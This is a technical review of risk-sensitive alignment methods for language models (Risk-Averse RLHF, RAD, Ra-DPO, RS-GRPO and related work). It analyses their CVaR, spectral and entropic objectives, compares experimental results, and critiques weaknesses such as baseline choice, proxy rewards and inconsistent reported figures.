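Chaudhary and colleagues quote the CVaR gradient with its threshold baseline, but their algorithm passes the selected responses to standard PPO. PPO subtracts the value function's prediction and then normalizes the results to average zero across the tokens in the batch. This changes which responses the update favors. Suppose ten responses have the integer rewards from −3 to 6, and the algorithm keeps the lowest four. The table compares the weights in the CVaR gradient with those from subtracting the average of the kept rewards, a simplified version of what PPO does.

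| Reward | Weight in the CVaR gradient | Weight after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the average as the baseline, the update makes two of the four worst responses more likely. It follows the gradient of the average reward within a fixed set of bad responses, so it favors the less bad responses in that set but not the six better responses outside it. This is close to the mistake that Tamar and colleagues warned about.

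The mistake matters much less if the prompt determines which responses fall in the tail. Suppose the four low scores come from four hard prompts, and any response the policy was likely to write to them would have scored among the worst four. The selection then depends only on the prompts, and the algorithm is doing ordinary RLHF on the hard ones. For each prompt, ∇ log π averages zero over the policy's possible responses, so any baseline gives a correct gradient on average.

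The film-review data are probably close to this case at the start of training. Untrained GPT-2 averaged about −2.6 on the hardest prompts and about zero over all prompts. Of the 25,000 test prompts, 1,822 scored below −2.8, and all but 16 of these came from negative reviews. The other 16 came from positive reviews that open with a criticism, such as one that begins by saying that a film about an old man crossing the country on a riding mower sounds boring. Half of the dataset's reviews are negative, so a tail of 40% could consist almost entirely of continuations of negative openings. In the Jigsaw training set, 30% of the texts are toxic, which is again more than the final tail of 20%.

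Each batch contains one response per prompt, and 194 batches of 128 make a single pass through the training data, so the algorithm never compares two responses to the same prompt. It therefore cannot separate the effect of an unlucky response from that of a hard prompt. As more hard prompts receive good continuations during training, unlucky responses will make up more of the tail, and the choice of baseline will matter more.

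### Results on film reviews and toxic text

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In the film-review task, the model reads up to 64 tokens of an IMDB review and writes up to 48 more, and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. The other two tasks reward non-toxic text. One uses Jigsaw, a dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with prompts of up to 8 tokens and continuations of up to 32. The other uses RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of web text, with prompts and continuations of up to 32 tokens each.

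The table gives average scores on the worst prompts from a random sample of 5,000 test prompts. Higher is better in every column. For the last two rows, it also gives the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
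| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

Risk-Averse RLHF scored highest on all three tasks. GPT-2's film-review score barely changed with either an added prompt instruction, such as "generate positive sentiment", or DExperts, which uses two other models to adjust token probabilities during generation. Quark, which fine-tunes a model to unlearn unwanted behavior, was tested using its published models. These are larger than the GPT-2 in these experiments but were not trained on Jigsaw. Ordinary RLHF is the most important comparison because it uses the same data, starting model and reward as Risk-Averse RLHF.

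The film-review gain over RLHF is the largest but the least certain. It is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per method. The gain is about ten standard errors for Jigsaw and five for RealToxicityPrompts, so the toxicity results are much stronger evidence that the method has an effect.

These scores are averages over responses to hard prompts, so they do not measure CVaR and can rise while the worst responses stay as bad as before. The paper's histograms show whole score distributions moving upwards, but its tables contain no average over the worst 5% or 1% of responses, which would directly test protection against rare harmful outputs. The toxicity tasks also define hard prompts broadly. The cutoff is a score of 5, and untrained GPT-2 averaged 3.58 over the whole RealToxicityPrompts test set, so the "tail" probably includes a large part of that set.

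Another weakness is that the same classifiers supplied both the training reward and the test scores. The results therefore show a higher proxy reward, but neither human readers nor a second classifier assessed whether the text had improved. The paper's examples give some reason to doubt that it had. One film-review prompt calls the film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The RLHF model's continuation stays partly critical and scores −1.50. In the risk-averse model's continuation, which scores 0.69, the acting "was fantastic" and the reviewer would watch the film over and over again. A reader would find that review incoherent, but the classifier scores only sentiment. The toxicity tasks suit the method better, because a polite continuation of a rude comment can make sense.

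### The larger model

The team also trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on film reviews. Because memory was limited, they used batches of 8 and low-rank adaptation, which updates only a small set of added weights. They ran each method once, and a 24-hour limit on computing time stopped the runs after 70% of the training data. The next table gives these results and the fuller figures for RealToxicityPrompts, which also come from single runs.

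| Model and task | Average, all prompts | Average, hard prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, film reviews: RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J, film reviews: Risk-Averse RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts: RLHF | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts: Risk-Averse RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

Memory could not hold a second copy of GPT-J, so a fine-tuned GPT-2 served as the reference model. The penalty therefore also penalizes GPT-J for modeling language better than GPT-2. On held-out positive reviews, GPT-J's average loss is about 0.61 nats per token lower than that of the fine-tuned GPT-2. If the gap is similar on GPT-J's own text, a 48-token continuation starts about 29 nats from the reference model, compared with a target of 6 in the GPT-2 runs. GPT-J's perplexity stayed near its original value of 21.6, so training evidently did not reduce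 its performance to GPT-2's level. But the experiment provides little evidence of how the method behaves with a normal penalty on a larger model.

Both models were old by 2024, and neither is a chat assistant. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test question answering and that results may differ in other domains and languages. Other researchers retested the method in 2026.

### Language quality

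In the film-review task, perplexity was 39.6 after supervised fine-tuning, 44.3 after RLHF and 47.4 after Risk-Averse RLHF. The last increase is small but consistent across the three runs, at about five standard errors. Chaudhary and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the model's text is coherent, and attribute the increase to more aggressive changes in sentiment.

The figures cannot support the claim about coherence, because the team measured how well each model predicts a fixed set of positive human reviews, not the perplexity of the generated text. A model could predict human reviews fairly well and still contradict its prompt whenever that raises its reward. The average loss on human text rose by 0.067 nats per token between RLHF and the risk-averse version, on top of the 0.11 that RLHF had added. The test text was all positive, and the models had been trained to write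 positively, so one might have expected the loss to fall. Training had apparently moved the models' positive reviews away from the kind people write.

The evidence against crude repetition is better. During training, the risk-averse model wrote at least as many tokens as the RLHF model and did not resort to repeating a word such as "great". The share of distinct words in its film-review continuations was 0.874, compared with 0.887 for RLHF, and the two models' shares of distinct word pairs and triples were almost identical. Values this high make sense only if distinct words were counted within each short text separately, so the measure would not detect a model that added the same enthusiastic sentence to every bad review.

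### Lower α, higher reward and higher perplexity

The team varied the schedule in the film-review task and kept ρ at 0.95. The rewards here are averages over 5,000 test prompts, including easy ones.

| Warm start (iterations) | α | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.62 | 47.0 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the reward and the perplexity. Most of the gain in reward came from the step to 0.3. The further step from 0.3 to 0.2 added 0.02 units of reward and 1.1 points of perplexity, so the gain doesn't seem to justify the rise in perplexity. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs in the main experiment, so the exact ordering may not be reliable.

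The first two rows do not support a long warm start, since the run that began discarding responses almost immediately earned slightly more reward. This does not refute the argument about blindness to success, because the share of responses kept still declined gradually in that run and the policy had already learned from positive text. A fair test would apply α = 0.4 from the first iteration or omit the supervised stage. The paper also treats a high ρ as aggressive risk aversion, although a high ρ means α is reached later.

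### What could explain the gain

The most revealing result is that Risk-Averse RLHF raised the overall average reward as well as the reward on hard prompts, and smaller values of α raised the average further. In Tetris, risk aversion improved the worst games but lowered the average. At the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, another policy can earn a higher average reward only by moving further from the reference model. If RLHF had reached that optimum with β = 0.2, the risk-averse policy's advantage of 0.29 on RealToxicityPrompts would require at least 1.45 extra nats of KL divergence. Either the risk-averse policy did move further, or the RLHF run stopped before reaching its optimum, which is plausible after a single pass through the data.

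The paper does not report divergence in its results tables or compare the methods at equal divergence. Both methods had a target of 6 nats, but the controller was too slow to enforce it. The runs used a gain of 0.0128 instead of the usual 0.1, so β could change by at most 0.26% per iteration and had to stay between 0.12 and 0.33 over the 194 iterations, regardless of the divergence. This narrow range also limits how much a controller that receives only low-scoring responses could have weakened the penalty. Some weakening is still possible, and the higher perplexity is consistent with a policy that moved further.

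Extra practice on hard prompts may also explain the additional improvement. When PPO averages its loss over 52 responses instead of 128, each response counts about 2.5 times as much. If most of the 52 come from hard prompts, the policy gets more training where it has the most room to improve. If so, the additional improvement should be larger on hard prompts, and it was. On RealToxicityPrompts, RLHF raised the supervised model's average by 1.14 units overall and 1.23 on hard prompts, and the risk-averse version added another 0.29 overall and 0.39 on hard prompts. For GPT-J, RLHF gained 1.07 overall and 1.16 on hard prompts over the untrained model, and the risk-averse version added another 0.23 and 0.40.

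That pattern suggests that the method did more than gain reward by moving further along the same reward-divergence curve. The evidence is not decisive, because easy prompts may already have been near the classifier's maximum score, leaving less room for improvement, and each comparison rests on one run. In the training curves, the film-review reward began to exceed RLHF's only after the program started discarding responses. This links the gain to the selection, but the selection could work through practice on hard prompts, larger divergence, or genuine aversion to bad responses.

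A few short runs could separate these explanations, since training GPT-2 took about an hour. RLHF with a lower β could match the divergence of the risk-averse policy, and RLHF that drew negative openings more often could match its share of hard prompts. To isolate risk aversion itself, the policy would have to write several responses to each prompt and learn from the worst of them. If that version improved the worst responses more than the other two did at the same divergence, the gain could be attributed to CVaR. The published data best support describing Risk-Averse RLHF as a way of giving hard prompts more weight.

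## Later methods and what they make risk-sensitive

Risk-Averse RLHF learns from one response per prompt, so it cannot separate low rewards caused by an unlucky response from those caused by a hard prompt. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that draws 32 responses to each prompt and identifies the tail within each set. Other teams have applied a risk measure to a separate harm score, to the model's drift from the reference model at each token, or to the best outcomes instead of the worst.

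### One model for many risk levels

Risk-Averse RLHF fixes α before training, so each risk level needs its own model. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose its value when using the model. Each training step pairs eight prompts with values of α drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The objective is CVaR of the regularised return G, in its threshold form. A small network predicts the tail threshold η from the prompt and α, so the program does not have to sort the responses and cut off a tail. The prediction moves in proportion to

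1 − (share of responses with G ≤ η) / α

At α = 0.5, 16 of the 32 responses should fall at or below the threshold. If 20 do, the expression is −0.25 and the threshold moves down. If 12 do, it is +0.25 and the threshold moves up.

The policy update gives each response this weight, apart from a constant that averages out:

−(η − G)₊ / α − (β/α if G ≤ η, otherwise 0)

The second term appears because making a response more likely lowers its return. With the ten rewards from −3 to 6 used earlier, α = 0.4, a threshold of 0 and no KL term, the three worst responses get weights of −7.5, −5 and −2.5, and the others get 0. After subtracting the average weight of −1.5 as a baseline, the three worst have weights of −6, −3.5 and −1, and the other seven have +1.5. All the good responses therefore become more likely, whereas Risk-Averse RLHF made two of the four worst more likely in the same example. The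 baseline does no harm here because the update keeps every response.

Models trained separately at each risk level with this update outperformed Risk-Averse RLHF in most cases. This is some evidence that the better gradient helps, although the two methods also differ in how many responses they sample per prompt.

To make one model respond to α, they freeze the original weights and add five sets of small corrections to the attention layers. A small network turns α into a mixture of the five. For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, this adds 0.74 million parameters and about 8% to the training time. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well, even after training. Averaging the raw token scores of two models trained at neighbouring risk levels also did worse. Such averaging is inherently limited. If a cautious model refuses 98% of the time, a bold one complies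 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time, averaging their scores equally gives the balanced answer only 4.8% of the time.

### Results across risk levels

The main safety task, Safe-RLHF, is named after an earlier method that limits the average harm of a model's output. Its prompts come from 19 categories of harm, and a 7-billion-parameter cost model scores the responses. For each test prompt, the team sampled 64 responses and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring fraction α. The table gives these averages for Pythia-70M at risk levels not used to train the risk-conditioned model. Higher values are safer, and the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.2 for the trained models.

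| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, one model per level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single risk-conditioned model almost matches four models that were each trained at the risk level they were tested on. The one model trained at α = 0.1 also comes close, trailing them by at most 0.10, so on this task a developer could train one cautious model and use it at every risk level. It even beats the model trained at α = 0.9 when the test covers the worst 80% of responses, so its caution does not reduce anything this score measures.

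The choice of α matters more for film reviews, where the score is the probability of positive sentiment. The model trained at α = 0.1 scores 0.66 on its worst fifth and 0.79 on its worst 80%, while the one trained at α = 0.9 scores 0.29 and 0.89. The risk-conditioned model scores 0.67 and 0.90, close to the better of the two in each case. Runs varied a lot on this task, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more.

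As a check on the cost model, the team used Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters, to rate the responses for safety only. It rated the models trained for each level safer than the risk-conditioned one in 49% to 56% of comparisons, so the two approaches look close by this measure too. The results tables do not report helpfulness, perplexity or divergence from the reference model, and they do not include ordinary RLHF.

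The published figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, which has 40 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They report 60 scores for the larger Risk-Averse RLHF models trained at a fixed level. Within each task, every score differs from its Pythia-70M counterpart by exactly the same amount, which is 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on film reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, tested only on Safe-RLHF, the difference is 0.11 for 18 of the 20 scores and 0.12 for the other two. Separate training runs with random seeds would not produce such constant gaps, so the results for the larger models cannot count as independent evidence.

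Some of the Pythia-70M figures are also inconsistent with one another. The model trained at α = 0.7 has average scores of 5.47, 6.85, 8.78 and 9.16 at the four test levels, which cover the lowest 13, 26, 39 and 52 of the 64 responses. These averages imply that the 27th to 39th lowest responses average 12.64 and the 40th to 52nd lowest average 10.30, which is impossible if both groups come from the same ranking. Drawing fresh samples at each level could cause small reversals, but would hardly explain a reversal of 2.3 units.

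The paper's guarantee for unseen risk levels is too loose to be useful. It bounds the shortfall from the best achievable CVaR by the shortfall at the trained levels plus 2Lh, where h is the gap between trained levels and L measures how fast CVaR can change with α. With h = 0.2 and a lowest α of 0.1, 2Lh is at least four times the range of possible returns, and the shortfall can never exceed that range anyway.

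### Why the risk level still has an effect

For a model that can represent any policy, the ordinary tilted policy maximises CVaR of the return at every α. Yet changing α clearly changes the risk-conditioned model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues varied the input α on the Safe-RLHF task and always measured the worst fifth of responses. The score was 8.55 at α = 0.16, 7.85 at 0.26 and 6.12 at 0.46.

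They measured the tail of the reward alone, without the KL term, but that cannot explain the difference. If all the risk levels led to the same policy, the worst fifth of its rewards would be the same at every level. The trained policies must therefore have stopped somewhere other than the common optimum.

This is probably because β is small. With β = 0.05, a response that scores 5 units below the rest leaves the tail only when its log-ratio is 100 nats lower than theirs, so its probability relative to theirs has to fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The sampler would stop producing the response long before that. In any realistic run, therefore, the KL term barely affects which responses fall in the tail, and the updates are close to those for CVaR of the reward.

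The small number of trainable parameters could also keep the model away from the optimum, and the published results do not distinguish this effect from that of early stopping. The spread of G among responses to the same prompt is zero at the optimum, so measuring it would be a simple way to check whether the model is close. If early stopping is the main cause, longer training should make models trained with different values of α more alike. A developer who wants α to keep its effect would do better to apply CVaR to the reward alone.

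### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the helpfulness score minus the KL penalty, while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores, in a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

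The condition comes from first-order stochastic dominance. Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a model's responses do not exceed. The reference model's costs dominate the policy's if

Q_ref(q) ≥ Q_π(q) for every q between 0 and 1

The policy is then at least as safe as the reference model at every quantile of cost, including the median and the worst responses. Equivalently, the policy exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference model does.

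Many pairs of models fail this test in both directions. Policies A and B from the first section are an example if we count the negative of each reward as a cost. A has the worse worst response, and B is worse at eight of the other nine ranks. Since strict dominance often gives no ranking, Chittepu and colleagues measure the gaps where the policy is cheaper and require their average to reach a target κ:

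average over q of ( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q) )₊ ≥ κ

This relaxation is the method's main weakness, because gaps where the policy is *more* costly than the reference count as zero. Suppose B is the reference model and training turns it into A. The eight improved ranks give an average gap of 1.7, so A meets a target of κ = 1 even though it has acquired a response that scores −10. The average cost falls by only 0.5, so A would fail a rule that required the average to fall by 1. The one-sided gap is never smaller than the drop in average cost, so any policy that meets Safe RLHF's limit also meets the unweighted dominance constraint with the same margin. The dominance constraint is therefore the weaker condition, although it is intended to be stronger.

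Weighting the ranks repairs much of this. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles Q(q) in which costlier ranks never get less weight than cheaper ones. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR puts all the weight on the worst fraction α, spread evenly. Chittepu and colleagues put such weights into the gap and show that

reduction in spectral risk = weighted gap where the policy is cheaper − weighted gap where it is costlier

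If the costlier part is zero, meeting the target κ guarantees that the spectral risk falls by at least κ. With the weights for CVaR at α = 0.1, only the worst of A's ten responses counts. A's worst response is worse than B's, so the gap is zero and A fails the constraint.

The training signal has a similar limitation. Where the policy already has a higher cost than the reference model, small changes in cost do not affect the one-sided gap. Chittepu and colleagues rewrite the gap as an optimal transport problem, which finds the lowest-cost way to move one distribution onto another, and add a smoothing term that makes it differentiable. At ranks where the policy has become worse, this smoothing is the only part of the constraint that can push the policy's cost back down. They write that the part where the policy has a higher cost usually approaches zero near convergence, but the constraint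 does not ensure this.

The KL penalty, with β = 0.1, applies only to the helpfulness reward and not to the cost distribution. A harmful response therefore keeps its full cost no matter how rare it becomes, and the choice of weights can change the optimal policy. But the cost distribution pools all prompts, so the problem of comparing scores across prompts returns.

### What the weights changed

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The table shows how much weight each version places on the tenth of responses with the highest costs and how it compared with Safe RLHF. The cost model classified responses to BeaverTails test prompts as safe or unsafe. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that none of the models had been trained on.

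| Version of RAD | Weight on costliest tenth | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| Linear, 2q | 19% | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Power, 3q² | 27% | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Exponential, proportional to e^(3q) | 27% | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100% | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |

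Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the supervised model. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as one would expect from the argument about the one-sided gap. A version based on a single high quantile reached only 88%, and its three runs varied widely. On HarmBench, the power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage. CVaR led by only 3.7 points, less than the variation between runs.

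RAD also uses a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, which could explain part of any difference in their results. The version with equal weights controls for this because it uses the same algorithm as RAD without emphasizing the tail. Switching from equal weights to CVaR raised the share of safe responses from 92% to 97%, although the runs with equal weights had a standard deviation of 5 points.

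RAD's most informative result is that its CVaR version had a clearly lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, but a slightly higher average cost and fewer wins on helpfulness. Tamar and colleagues' Tetris player showed the same tradeoff, but Risk-Averse RLHF did not. RAD is therefore better evidence that a risk measure can make a language model accept a worse average in exchange for a better tail, though it measured costs with the same cost model it used for training.

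### Risk at every token

Risk-Averse RLHF and RAD measure risk over complete responses. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the risk measure again at every token. Its method, Ra-DPO, trains directly on preference pairs, as DPO does.

A static risk measure is applied once, to the distribution of final outcomes. A nested one is applied at every step, working backwards from the end of the response, to the values of the steps that follow. Suppose a response has two tokens, each chosen by a coin toss. If the first token is "yes", the final reward is 0 or 8, depending on the second token. If it is "no", the reward is 4 or 6. The static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst two of the four outcomes, 0 and 4, which gives 2. The nested version first takes the worst half of the outcomes after each opening token, which is 0 after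 "yes" and 4 after "no", and then the worst half of those two values, which is 0.

A nested CVaR is more cautious than a static one because its pessimism compounds. The adversary behind CVaR can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every token instead of only once. Over 100 tokens, the total factor can reach 2.7 at α = 0.99 and 169 at α = 0.95. This explains why the film-review experiments with Ra-DPO used levels between 0.95 and 0.99, which would have little effect in a static measure.

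Zhang and colleagues prefer nested measures because the best decision at each step then depends only on the current state, whereas under a static measure it can depend on the history. This advantage matters less for language models, since the state already contains all the text so far.

In the final training loss, the risk measure acts on the distance from the reference model. For a response y, the method computes

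D(x, y) = Σ_t Φ( log [ π_ref(z | x, y_<t) / π(z | x, y_<t) ] )

where z is a next token drawn from the reference model and Φ is the risk measure, either CVaR or entropic risk. If Φ were the ordinary mean, each term would be the forward KL divergence at that position. TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO, uses exactly that sum.

The paper leaves it unclear which tail Φ should emphasise. Its definitions require Φ to be concave, which suggests the low tail, but it later describes the risk-averse choice as convex, which suggests the high one. The low tail contains words that the policy has made more likely, and the high tail contains words that it has made rarer, so the two choices guard against different kinds of drift. In the earlier example, where "superb" rises from 3% to 30%, the forward KL at that position is 0.247 nats. At a level of 0.95, averaging the lowest log-ratios gives 0.243,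 and averaging the highest gives 0.326.

Let u be the usual DPO margin, which is β times the difference in log-ratio between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. The loss is then

−log σ( u − c · [ β · D(x, y_l) − β · D(x, y_w) ] )

In the first version of Ra-DPO, c is 1. Minimising this loss reduces the drift measured along the rejected response but also rewards more drift along the preferred one. The second version makes c adjustable and blocks the gradient through the preferred response's term, which then serves only as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues made this change to stabilise training.

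They tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2 Large and on a dataset of 170,000 conversations with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Ra-DPO generally ranked preference pairs at least as accurately as TDPO while drifting less from the reference model. They then compared the conversation models' answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with those of a fixed opponent. After a correction for length, the win rates were:

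| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7% |
| TDPO, better version | 53.0% |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.9% |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 55.7% |

The paper names two different opponents, GPT-4 and an OpenAssistant model with 12 billion parameters. Only the OpenAssistant model is plausible, since the paper's models are too small to beat GPT-4 more than half the time.

The improvement over TDPO is larger than the reported uncertainty of about half a point, but ranking accuracy, average drift and win rate do not measure whether the worst responses improved. The method makes departure from the reference model risk-sensitive, so it adds no extra penalty for a harmful response that the reference model would also give. This is a reasonable target when the main danger is losing the reference model's abilities, but preventing rare harm still depends mostly on the preference data.

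*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, December 2025), from the same group, addresses harm by adding a separate cost and applying nested risk measures to both reward and cost. Training first aligns the model for helpfulness and then for safety. This order can work because two exponential tilts in succession equal one tilt by the combined score, so the second stage can start from the helpful model. Unlike Safe RLHF, the method avoids adjusting the policy and the weight on safety at the same time. The team reports high helpfulness, strong safety and far fewer rare but severe unsafe responses.

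### Seeking risk in order to explore

Mathematics training calls for the opposite attitude to risk. When a program can check answers, a wrong attempt costs little, and one correct solution among many failures is the most useful thing a model can learn from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, therefore replace the average reward for each prompt with entropic risk at a positive λ, which favors the best outcomes. Their algorithm, RS-GRPO, changes only the advantage in GRPO. For response i out of N,

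A_i = (1/λ) · [ exp(λ r_i) / ( (1/N) · Σ_j exp(λ r_j) ) − 1 ]

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the reward minus the group average. The next table shows a prompt's total weight in the update when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The total weight is the sum of the absolute values of the 16 advantages.

| Correct answers out of 16 | λ near 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 4.28 | 3.73 |
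| 8 | 8.00 | 6.09 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The ordinary update concentrates on prompts that the model solves half the time and gives rare successes and rare failures equal weight. At λ = 8, a prompt with one success gets 15 times the weight of a prompt with one failure. Setting λ = −8 would reverse this and concentrate training on the last few errors on prompts that the model nearly always solves. That suits safety, where a single bad response can do harm. On hard problems, it would lead to the "blindness to success" that Greenberg and colleagues described.

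Risk-Averse RLHF can also give hard prompts more weight, but it learns from their low-scoring responses. By contrast, when one of 16 responses to a prompt is correct, RS-GRPO learns mainly from that response.

Jiang and colleagues first demonstrated the benefit on a problem with 100 possible actions. The best action had a reward of 1, and the policy started concentrated around another with a reward of 0.6. During training, the policy's reward stayed at 0.6 when λ was below 4 and rose to 1 when λ was 4 or more.

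They also prove that an ordinary policy-gradient step can make the best action less likely. Suppose the best action has a probability of 0.1%, the action worth 0.6 has 90%, and actions worth nothing have the rest. The average reward is 0.54, so the second-best action is above average, and it is so common that its gains outweigh those of the best action. For small steps, the best action's probability falls by 4.2% per unit of step size. At λ = 8 it still falls, but by only 0.4%, and at λ = 16 it rises by 4.2%. Beyond some value, though, increasing λ slows learning because the factor 1/λ shrinks every update.

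These calculations average over all possible actions. In real training, a solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about one in 60 groups of 16 answers. RS-GRPO can make much better use of rare successes, but only when they are sampled, because every advantage is zero at any λ if all the answers in a group are wrong.

The main experiments trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, including competition problems. The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. RS-GRPO consistently improved pass@k over standard GRPO, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or improved.

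The derivation leaves out the KL penalty, and adding one shows why the method depends on a reliable reward. In the four-response example with β = 1 and λ = 1, maximising entropic risk minus the penalty gives the overrated string 16.2% of the probability, compared with 3.7% under the standard objective. Insults rise from 0.1% to 7.3%, because removing bad responses barely improves the objective and nearly all the divergence comes from raising the probability of the highest-scoring response. An exact answer checker gives its highest score to a correct answer, but a learned reward model may give it to the response it overrates most.

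Two related methods, RiskPO and RVPO, use other measures. RiskPO, which also uses rewards from answer checking, replaces the mean with a weighted combination of several regions of the reward distribution, giving more weight to difficult questions. RVPO penalises variance, so an unusually high score counts against a policy just as an unusually low one does.

### The methods compared

| Method | Risk measure | What it acts on | Role of the KL term |
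|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning (Liu and colleagues) | CVaR, with α as an input | Regularised return, within each prompt | Inside the risk measure |
| RAD (Chittepu and colleagues) | Spectral risk, including CVaR | Cost distribution relative to the reference model's, across prompts | Separate penalty on the helpfulness objective |
| Ra-DPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Nested CVaR or entropic risk | Log-ratio to the reference model at each token | The risk measure replaces the mean in a token-level forward KL term |
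| Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Nested CVaR or entropic risk | Reward and cost, token by token | Penalty at each token |
| RS-GRPO (Jiang and colleagues) | Entropic risk with positive λ | Reward, within each prompt | Left out of the derivation |
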